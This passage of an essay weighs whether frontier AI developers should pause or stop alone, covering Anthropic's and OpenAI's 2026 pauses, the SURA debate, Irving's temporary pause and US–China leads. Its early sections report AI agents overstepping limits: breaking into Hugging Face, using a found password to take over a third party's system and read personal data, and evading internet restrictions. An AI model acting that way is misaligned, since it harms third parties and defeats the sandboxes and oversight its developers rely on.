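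### Mythos and the pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. Amodei led the research team that built the model, and Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued publicly for caution. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* presents the staged release as a precedent for Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic offered Mythos only to about forty companies, so that they could repair their software. An unauthorised group got access through a contractor on the day of the announcement.

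The comparison with GPT-2 is a little unfair, because OpenAI was then mostly a research organisation with little to sell, whereas Anthropic had customers who would have paid for Mythos. According to Amodei, Anthropic had models of this class in February and released them generally in June, after improving its safeguards against hacking. Outsiders can confirm the restricted launch and the June release, but not the February date. Even if the delay lasted only from April to June, it is one of the best examples of restraint on record, because the model worked and competitors were catching up. However, the delay slowed sales but not necessarily research, since a company's own researchers can use a model that it holds back from customers.

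In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Kahn (2026) noted in a Fortune newsletter. Anthropic had incidents too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training in some environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which it tests models. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams temporarily stopped developing new features.

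Anthropic later described these incidents in its stock-market filing. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a mistake in tests run with an outside partner left four models with internet access, and they reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One early model, working on a task it could not complete, found a stored password and took over a third party's system. It then obtained more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had informed everyone affected and found no sign that the models were trying to escape human oversight.

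OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions. The Associated Press reported that the company had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

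Both companies gave something up by pausing, and the pauses show that a frontier developer can stop part of its work without collapsing. They are weaker evidence that the companies acted on principle, because a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers also has to think about lawsuits and regulators. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited an open letter from AI company employees for the pauses. Roon, a commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, wished that companies would act "proactively" next time. The shelved release was more proactive than the training pauses, since OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public could use the model, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it, because a product that ignores its instructions is hard to sell.

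### Nathan Calvin's list and Dario Amodei's

After Amodei called in September for slower development, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to conflict with that call. Mowshowitz reproduces the list with Amodei's reply.

| Calvin's example | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business from before his call to slow down |
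| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | The same |
| Huge use of computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
| Version 3 of the RSP, which drops the promises to slow or stop alone | Anthropic needed flexibility |
| A weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside the RSP, with no binding rules on internal use | The same |
| A letter to Congress that blamed the hacking incidents on misconfiguration, not on misaligned goals | Anthropic could have handled it better |
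| The comment "you can't do safety from second place", after the White House accord on AI | The same |
| The draft federal bill | The same |

The filing supports Calvin on computing power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion. They include at least $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic concluded or amended the SpaceXAI agreements between May and October, so Amodei's answer that the deals came before his essay may not be true of all of them. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors would expect to hear this from any frontier developer, but it is awkward for a company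 that wants the whole industry to build better AI more slowly.

Calvin slightly overstates the change to the RSP, because Anthropic still promises to delay while it has a significant lead. He seems right about the letter to Congress, which the company has since backed away from. Misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. Fortune reports that Anthropic itself found that Mythos 5 showed "motivated reasoning" and continued to believe it was in a simulation. Amodei qualified the remark about second place in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that a company can raise its rivals' standards without being in the lead, though less powerfully.

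Amodei answered with a list of his own, of things from the past year that he thought had helped safety and cost Anthropic money or goodwill:

- **State laws.** Anthropic backed SB 53 and argued for a stronger version when this was politically risky. The risk was real. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reports that David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser when he made his accusation of fear-mongering, which he aimed at Clark.
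- **Biological safeguards.** Its filters are so strict that they block a lot of legitimate biology, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Any biologist with an account can check this.
- **Mythos.** Keeping it from general release probably used up a large part of a lead of several months.
- **Power to block models.** In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued for giving government this power, and critics attacked him for it. An essay costs less than a delayed product, and the draft bill would have made the power hard to use.
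- **The dispute of February 2026.** Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, and the Pentagon treated it as a security risk. Amodei says this could have seriously damaged the company.
- **Export controls.** It supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, which annoys industry partners it depends on. The limits also hold back its Chinese competitors.
- **Chinese customers.** It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even through other countries. It also tries to stop competitors from training their models on Claude's answers, though this protects its own business too.
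- **Publications.** It puts a great deal of work into long reports on the risks of its models.
- **Shares.** It recently gave 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit.

Amodei concluded that his list far outweighs Calvin's. Mowshowitz accepts that several of the acts were expensive and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he suspects circumstances sometimes forced Anthropic to act as it did.

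Most of Calvin's examples are about whether Anthropic is speeding up AI or resisting rules that would slow it, while Amodei's are mostly about whether the company gives up money for safety. A company can spend heavily on filters, lose a Pentagon contract and still be one of the main reasons that AI is improving so quickly. Of Amodei's nine examples, only Mythos involved waiting, and that wait was before a release. His list is good evidence against the view that Anthropic cares only about money, but it doesn't address the objection that the company should build less.

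### The measures of November 2026

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to one step whatever others did: giving outside evaluators much the same access as an employee. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the company would go no further alone, but on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, it went somewhat further.

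The largest measure was a delay to pretraining. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic put off training its next model from November until January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks, to allow time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and align it better. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He thought six weeks was substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

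Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment and security work is exempt. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the company had postponed full internal use of one model and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused general release of new frontier models. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that dozens of employees had moved to safety work and more than 100 would follow.

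Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, tried to estimate how much these measures slow AI development, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues while the training run is delayed. The 14-day rule has a larger effect because it applies again with each new AI model. If Anthropic followed the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

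These numbers depend on an uncertain model of events that haven't happened, so they may not be accurate to the day. But the general point doesn't depend on that model. METR, which had worked inside Anthropic from August to October, estimated that Anthropic's AI models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if Anthropic had stopped all research for six weeks, it would have made as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92.

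Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. Anthropic accepts between a sixth and a quarter of that when acting alone. One would expect this of a company that believes the replacement argument, and roughly the same of a company that wants credit for caution without giving up much. The share price doesn't show which explanation is right. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day because the company was joining a major stock index.

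Amodei makes the broadest promise in the same essay. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI published a similar promise on the same day, which Tech Trenches summarises as saying that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asking its rivals to commit to the same. Neither company said which test result, or whose judgement, would make it stop. Hubinger has said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, so lacking one is evidently not enough to make the company stop.

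### A delay that only the company can see

Tech Trenches questions the November delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training start, and Anthropic decides when the work on security and alignment is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its computing power for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant pretence.

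There is some outside evidence for the delay. Anthropic had mentioned it in its filing of 26 October, five weeks before the essay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the filing described a wait of more than a month to protect the model against theft, and warned investors that safety measures might slow Anthropic's progress and reduce its revenue. False statements in such a filing can lead to lawsuits, which is why even Tech Trenches believes Anthropic moved something. Some news reports went further than the filing. NDTV wrote that Anthropic had "paused training" of the model, but a company can't pause a training run it hasn't started. The difference matters because moving a start date is much easier than pausing a run.

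The filing also shows that the delay predated November. Investors first read about it as a business risk, and the public later heard about it as an example of responsibility. Both descriptions can be true, but Anthropic would also want to protect model weights from thieves for commercial reasons, and Amodei's essay gave more prominence to alignment.

The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. A study of why a model makes mistakes might help align it and also make it more capable. Amodei thinks an evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches notes that he didn't say anyone would monitor the 14 days or publish a record of which projects used the new model.

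Anthropic has already let in embedded evaluators, who could verify whether it slows down. In September Amodei called them the key step in verifying any such commitment. They could see a training schedule before the company announced a change to it, then compare the schedule with the announcement. They could also check the records of what each new model did in its first 14 days. Publication is the weak point, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the company's speed. For the January start date, an evaluator would only need to publish two dates and say whether the computing power set aside for the run had gone to another model.

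## What would happen if one company stopped alone?

Anthropic delayed only one training run in November 2026, and Amodei's essay about the delay also explained why he would not go further. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage that Lifland quotes. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits will be great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He has promised to stop if he changes his mind about safety.

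Amodei must mean a stop by everyone when he calls stopping "infeasible", because Anthropic could cancel its own next training run tomorrow. His point about authoritarian states is mainly a reason for the United States as a whole not to stop, since OpenAI and Google would presumably stay ahead of Chinese developers if only Anthropic stopped. To show that Anthropic shouldn't stop alone, he needs the replacement argument, or some other reason to think the company does good by continuing.

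In September Amodei gave such a reason. He described a middle way between building AI too fast, which he called reckless, and not building it, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic would build carefully, succeed commercially and make companies compete on safety, in a "race to the top". Mowshowitz quotes an example in which Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Amodei says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

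Mowshowitz likes this but thinks Anthropic is pushing its rivals both to improve their safety and to build superintelligence sooner. He considers even Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, Anthropic's example does good only if rivals copy its caution more than its speed.

In the November essay, Amodei argued that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that the risk is fixed, as it is when rolling dice. This is a good answer to fatalism, but it doesn't show that continuing is better than stopping, because developers can choose to stop too.

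### Alexander's case against SURA

Alexander published *Against SURA* on LessWrong around the start of November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who disagrees with it, quotes its definition and summarises its argument. SURA makes three demands of people who take alignment seriously:

- Their companies must stop, even if they expect the race to go on without them.
- Employees should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their employer is better than its rivals.
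- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to continue.

Alexander's complaint is that SURA's supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

He supports Plan A, a global pause, but thinks it will probably fail and that a large part of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on Plan C. In Vitalik's summary of Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can, then agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They use their lead to make one system safe and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

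Preparing for Plan A means raising public concern, informing politicians and developing technology to check that others have stopped. Plan C depends on having companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment, and SURA would take those people out of the race. Alexander thinks SURA would ruin Plan C, the fallback, for the sake of Plan A, the first choice, and that it isn't even good for Plan A.

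An example with invented numbers shows what this argument depends on. Let *p* be the chance that Plan A happens, *a* the chance of survival if it does, and *c* the chance of survival under Plan C. The overall chance of survival is *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*c*. Suppose that calls for one company to stop alone raise *p* from 10% to 15% but reduce *c* by a fifth.

| | Plan C is fairly promising | Plan C is nearly hopeless |
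|---|---|---|
| *a*: survival under Plan A | 90% | 90% |
| *c* without SURA | 50% | 10% |
| *c* with SURA | 40% | 8% |
| **Overall survival without SURA** | **54%** | **18%** |
| **Overall survival with SURA** | **47.5%** | **20.3%** |

The same campaign does harm in the middle column and good in the last one. With these numbers, they cancel if *c* starts at about 20%. People who share MIRI's view of alignment can therefore reasonably support SURA, while people who think alignment is more manageable can reasonably oppose it.

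### Do calls to stop weaken the fallback?

Zvi thinks Alexander's strongest point is that Plan A probably won't happen. But he doubts that calls to stop damage Plan C. He accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage it, but expects reasonable ones to help both plans. For example, a company that fears losing its staff might give those who remain more of what they ask for. In the example above, *c* would then rise, and SURA would be worthwhile in both columns. If Alexander is right that SURA also makes Plan A less likely, it does harm in both. They disagree mainly about whether each effect is positive or negative, and neither offers a measurement.

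Zvi also distinguishes between what humanity should do and what one person or group should do. The world should prepare for both plans, but a campaigner can work on one while somebody else works on the other. The effect of researchers leaving also depends on how many leave. If every alignment researcher at Anthropic left at once, it would be hard to carry out Plan C, but if one in fifty left and gave a public warning, the company would lose little research and the public might learn a lot.

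Zvi says that people quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works". Coxon's resignation is the best recent evidence. Alignment research lost nothing when he left, because he didn't work on it, and his announcement reached a huge audience. In his conference report, Zvi says Coxon and the Hugging Face attack did much to alert the public and Washington. This suggests that resignations can attract attention, but it's hard to separate Coxon's effect from that of the attack, which OpenAI had disclosed only weeks earlier. Attention is also only a step towards a pause, and the tenth such resignation will probably attract much less than the first.

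### A pause that can end

Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea, and says Alexander admits this deep in his post. In Irving's stronger version, one frontier developer announces that it has stopped capability research. This could mean stopping all its frontier training runs, or also stopping smaller experiments aimed at improving capabilities.

The company defines the pause itself, based on its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It says it would like to work with other companies and countries to strengthen its definition over time and make it more compatible with their definitions. It moves staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

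This design avoids much of Alexander's objection. The company keeps the people it would need for Plan C, can still earn money from its products, and knows what it will do if the race continues.

Being able to resume also makes pausing a much better bet. Suppose a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by *B* percentage points if others follow and raises it by *L* points if they don't. It is worth trying if the chance that they follow is greater than *L*/(*L* + *B*). If *B* is 9 and a temporary pause has an *L* of only 1, the chance must be above 10%. If the company left the race permanently and *L* was 5, the chance would have to be above about 36%. These numbers are invented too, but they show why an argument against quitting permanently may not apply to a temporary pause.

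How much the company would lose depends heavily on what it stops. Lifland estimates that a delay like Anthropic's, which lets research continue, gains only a few days. The narrower version of Irving's pause might therefore do little harm to the company but also give the world little extra time. If the company stopped smaller experiments as well, it would lose more, and the pause would convince rivals more for that reason.

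Irving does not think it would be easier to ask companies to promise to pause if others do, even though a company willing to stop alone would seem likely to stop alongside its competitors. Irving's reason is that a company making such a promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing and how they will respond, which companies seldom do. If Google promised to pause when OpenAI did, it would have to decide whether OpenAI had really stopped and whether some experiment under another name broke the deal. Google would not have to judge OpenAI's conduct if it paused on its own terms.

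Irving's plan doesn't entirely avoid this difficulty, since the company that pauses must eventually decide whether the others have followed. But if every company waits until it is sure about the others, they all keep building, whereas a company that stops first at least gives the others an actual pause to respond to. It would still need to set in advance a deadline and a test for whether the others have followed. Otherwise it could resume after a week because nobody seemed serious, or stay paused indefinitely because somebody might be about to join.

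### Is Plan C different from ordinary racing?

Vitalik compares Plan C with a post by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur. Vitalik considers the post openly domineering and jingoistic, and finds Alexander's tone much wiser. But he thinks the two plans are functionally the same, because in both, the people who trust themselves accelerate so that nobody worse gets there first.

Vitalik bases his objection on Alexander's earlier essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, which called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for good and bad people. Vitalik thinks Plan C is the opposite of what Alexander used to defend. Racing does look like a symmetric weapon, since more chips help a reckless company as much as a careful one. Vitalik blames a "small-coalition" mentality among AI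 thinkers in the San Francisco area, by which he seems to mean hoping that a trusted few will win instead of looking for rules that nearly everyone could accept.

Plan C differs from ordinary racing only in that the careful companies are meant to stop near the end and use their lead to work on safety. Until then, an outsider would see the same chip purchases and training runs. That difference rests on a promise about what a company will do when it has the most powerful technology in the world and investors who want to sell it. Anthropic has already withdrawn most of one promise to pause, so Vitalik has good reason to want something firmer.

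*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reprints part of Alexander's reply on X. Alexander says that his first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. He accepts that those companies might fail to arrange one, but he doesn't think people should press the better side to surrender when bargaining fails.

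He offers four comparisons. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and wouldn't want their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He also thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it, because if honest people left, bad ones would dominate public debate.

The comparison with elections misses an important difference, which is that an election happens on a fixed date and somebody wins it whoever drops out. Superintelligence has no fixed date, and a strong competitor makes the others hurry, so a company that withdraws might delay the outcome for everyone. Supporting the careful company as the lesser evil is also harder to defend, because its AI might itself be the disaster.

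Pace's comparisons focus on this last point. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, a country called Badistan secretly builds enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction and take power, so Thirdistan races to do the same first. He also imagines TwitBook, a social network so addictive that people are dying, and a competitor, FaceSpace, which is just as deadly but whose builders plan to fix it once everyone has joined. Pace asks whether you should reward or join the second group in each case, or condemn it as well.

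In the first two stories, the government making the decision has already dealt with the first threat and can punish the second group without letting the first one win. The stories help in thinking about what governments should do to AI companies, but a chief executive isn't in that position. A company thinking of stopping alone is closer to a militia deciding whether to disband while the cartels are marching on the capital and the government is doing nothing, and many people would hesitate to say it should.

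Pace's final example is better. An AI safety company starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and its own staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay. Someone who thinks a careful developer's system would probably be safe will say that Anthropic isn't building a doomsday device. The analogy can't settle that disagreement about how dangerous the system would be.

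### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland explains that the AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, and as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the Americans are serious. During the pause, the United States would try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would try to slow China down as well.

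This is similar to Irving's pause but on a national scale. A government can make all its companies stop together, so no American company would gain from another's restraint. It can also negotiate with Beijing, which Anthropic can't. The plan gives Anthropic a strong reason to ask for a national pause, but it doesn't show whether the company should stop if the government refuses.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small". He says little about international coordination, so Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a slowdown within the United States would be enough. Lifland's group believes getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. If the group is right, no company or country has a long enough lead to finish the work alone.

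They also want different rules. Amodei favours checkpoints. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a model that reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use. Lifland's group would rather limit the computing power that companies can spend on AI research. It supports Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days but doesn't think it goes far enough. In the group's modelling, a wait that began in January 2027 and covered every improvement would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

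### How long are the leads?

A developer that pauses gives up some of its lead, so the length of these leads matters to everyone in the dispute.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He also thinks the American companies are only a few months apart, and November's releases fit that view. Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, lists new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and was three points behind on another. Public releases are an imperfect guide, because companies may have better models they haven't released.

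If Anthropic stopped now, its customers could move to models that are about as good, so its withdrawal alone is less likely to slow frontier AI development for long. But this parity is just as much a problem for Plan C, because a company level with its rivals has hardly any lead to use for safety work.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to that estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

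IFP, a think tank, estimated the American lead from computing power instead. The leading American companies have about sixteen times as much as their Chinese counterparts, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese developers close half of that gap, about six and a half months, through distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one).

ChinaTalk prefers to call this "drafting", a term from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. Chinese companies can also copy methods that American companies have already proved, steal secrets, and buy training data much more cheaply once it is a few months old. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies lose some of this help. ChinaTalk therefore thinks that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.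 Holding back releases might even widen the real gap, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from.

A rough calculation suggests that American companies could make a large cut in their computing power and still stay ahead of China. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, each accounts for a little over three months of the 13-month lead. American companies that gave up half their computing power would then lose about a quarter of that lead.

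These findings support a national slowdown much more strongly than a stop by one company. If only Anthropic stopped, Chinese developers could keep advancing by drawing on the work of OpenAI and Google.

If defences against distillation improve, China will fall further behind, but its progress will also depend less on America's, so an American slowdown would slow China less. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data developers collect for distillation by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. The safeguards are weakest in programming, because customers can still see a model's actions and copiers can check code by running it. ChinaTalk thinks that China has relied most on distillation in programming and is closest to the United States there, which matters because programming is the skill most useful for automating AI research.

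Some developers, in China and elsewhere, publish their models' weights so that anyone can run them. Vitalik sympathises with these developers, but others see them as the main obstacle to any pause, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If the gap with China is a reasonable guide, an American company that stopped would have about seven to nine months before anyone could download the equivalent of today's best public models.

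### Do rivals copy restraint?

Rivals were quickest to copy a step that hardly slows development. Within a day of Amodei's call for embedded evaluators in September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would have them too. OpenAI announced its arrangement about two months later. Mowshowitz called its evaluators "somewhat embedded" and says in *AI #197* that OpenAI is allowing "at least some form" of them. So Anthropic's example seems to have worked, though OpenAI may not have gone as far. OpenAI also published figures showing how well its base models, which it has not yet trained to follow instructions, have predicted text over time. It suggested that others could use this measure to help pace frontier AI development.

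There is less evidence that anyone copied the pauses in training. Anthropic paused some of its training in the summer, as OpenAI did, but it had discovered incidents of its own that would have given it reason to pause anyway. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, although one of its staff, Logan Kilpatrick, had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google doesn't appear to have followed another company's pause, but the releases don't prove that it ignored the calls for restraint, because a company can release models while it slows the training of their successors.

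It is too early to judge whether anyone will copy the measures Anthropic announced on 30 November. Amodei's story about recruits suggests that rivals copy a practice when it helps them hire. Evaluators may help with hiring and don't drive customers away. If a company delays a model, its rivals can win customers by not delaying theirs, so the quick response on evaluators is weak evidence that they would also pause.

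An earlier attempt to get all developers to pause together also failed. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies carried on. But none of them had paused first, so we can't tell from this whether the others would have followed.

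### What have governments done?

Supporters of SURA hope a company giving up a valuable business would frighten governments into acting. So far the American and Chinese governments have both refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus. After the autumn conference, Zvi wrote that the American government was actively obstructing the companies' attempts to slow down, though he hoped this could change quickly.

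No frontier developer has stopped, so both governments were responding to speeches, incidents and partial measures. Their refusal is a reason to doubt that a complete stop would persuade them, but it isn't a direct test.

NDTV Profit reports that Amodei thinks companies may need limited exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, before they can act together. Alexander's second choice, a pause among the most careful companies, could also need an exemption. Irving's pause has the advantage that a company doesn't need one to stop its own work.

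Amodei does not think competition with China rules out every slowdown. Mowshowitz summarises him as saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei worries more about secret cheating on an international agreement.

More than two dozen researchers have proposed making cheating harder by having chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models, and instead produce chips that can only run existing models, during a pause of perhaps ten years. They think this could work because a few companies dominate much of the supply chain. Their proposal makes a global pause look more feasible than Amodei suggests, though governments would have to impose it.

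Some people in the industry would oppose on principle giving officials the power to switch off AI. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who would hold that power. A voluntary pause doesn't give it to them, so people like Le Pogam may find one easier to accept than a law.

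### What would a trial pause have to show?

Much of this dispute is about how rivals would react, and a company could learn something about that by stopping. It would first have to publish what it was stopping, for how long, and what others would have to do to count as following. Embedded evaluators could check that the company, and any rival that claimed to have joined, had stopped. They would need to look at training and research, because new releases often come from work done months earlier.

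A six-week trial would probably also be too short, and three or four months would be more informative. OpenAI took only a day to promise embedded evaluators but about two months to announce them, and a pause would be much harder to organise. But American companies lead one another by only about three or four months, so the company running the trial would have to risk its position.

The best time to start a pause would be when there has been no recent accident, because if two companies pause after their agents have broken into other people's systems, nobody can tell whether one influenced the other. Anthropic's current delay is better in this respect, because Amodei says no incident caused it.

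If a rival verifiably cut its own research and said it was responding to the pause, this would be strong evidence against the claim that others always carry on. If nobody responded, a lone stop would seem less promising, though a longer pause or one by a different company might still work. Governments' reactions would matter too, since a pause that led to serious talks could be worthwhile even if every other company kept training.

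The company would also have to show that it had used the time well. Amodei says a slower pace is worthwhile only if companies use it to strengthen their safeguards. An evaluator could ask at the start of the delay which safety problems made the next training run too risky, and at the end whether anyone had solved them. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but so far only Anthropic is set to judge that progress.

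## Does the charge apply to funders, researchers and campaigners?

Most people who fear AI can't pause a training run, because they don't run a frontier developer. They make grants, do research, campaign for new laws, or work in unrelated jobs. If their fear commits them to anything, it must be to something they can do themselves, such as refusing to fund or work on a dangerous project.

### Early money for the companies

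People who feared AI helped fund all three of the best-known frontier developers. Landau-Taylor (2025) describes this in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a hostile essay in Palladium magazine. Peter Thiel, a donor to the Singularity Institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events and became the company's first investor. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and gave heavily to rationalist causes, also invested early. In 2015 Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter at a conference on AI safety, and months later they helped found OpenAI.

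In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million, and Karnofsky took a seat on its board. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela, gave up his OpenAI seat because of the conflict of interest, and Helen Toner, who had once worked for him, replaced him. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX later invested $500 million in the company.

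Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it expected more benefit from the partnership with OpenAI than from the $30 million it was giving. Microsoft invested $1 billion two years later, so OpenAI could probably have found the $30 million elsewhere. The board seat was a serious attempt to influence the company, but it failed in November 2023. Toner and other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been candid with them, but he returned within days and she left the board.

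A funder who paid for a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017 because they thought it would make OpenAI more careful was acting on that belief. The grant now looks like a mistake, but that does not show the funder was insincere. To be consistent, they would have to admit the mistake and change course. Landau-Taylor reports that leading figures in the movement have since said they regret helping to launch these companies.

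The movement probably helped the companies more by sending them staff than by giving them money. According to Landau-Taylor, effective altruists invited the companies' leaders to speak and recruit at their conferences from 2015. The practice became contentious only in 2022, when prominent members started to criticise the companies publicly, and it has never completely stopped. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to effective altruists, has listed jobs at frontier developers. Advising someone to do alignment research at OpenAI is much easier to defend than advising them to take any job there and hope to gain influence.

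Some funders also have money at stake. Michael Dickens, a writer in the EA movement, briefly reviewed several grantmakers and found financial conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund. A conflict of interest doesn't mean that anyone made a bad grant. But a funder with a stake in Anthropic could publish the size of that stake and let someone without a stake decide on applications from groups that want to shut Anthropic down.

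### Did the movement start the race?

Landau-Taylor thinks the movement caused what it feared. By telling clever, ambitious people that superintelligent AI was possible and would be immensely powerful, it inspired some of them to try to build it. He says this was easy to foresee. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, why they expected their publicity to help when it might speed up the research. Both agreed that it might well make things worse, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. This is his recollection of private conversations, but Altman has also credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in building advanced AI, though he may have enjoyed embarrassing a critic by saying so.

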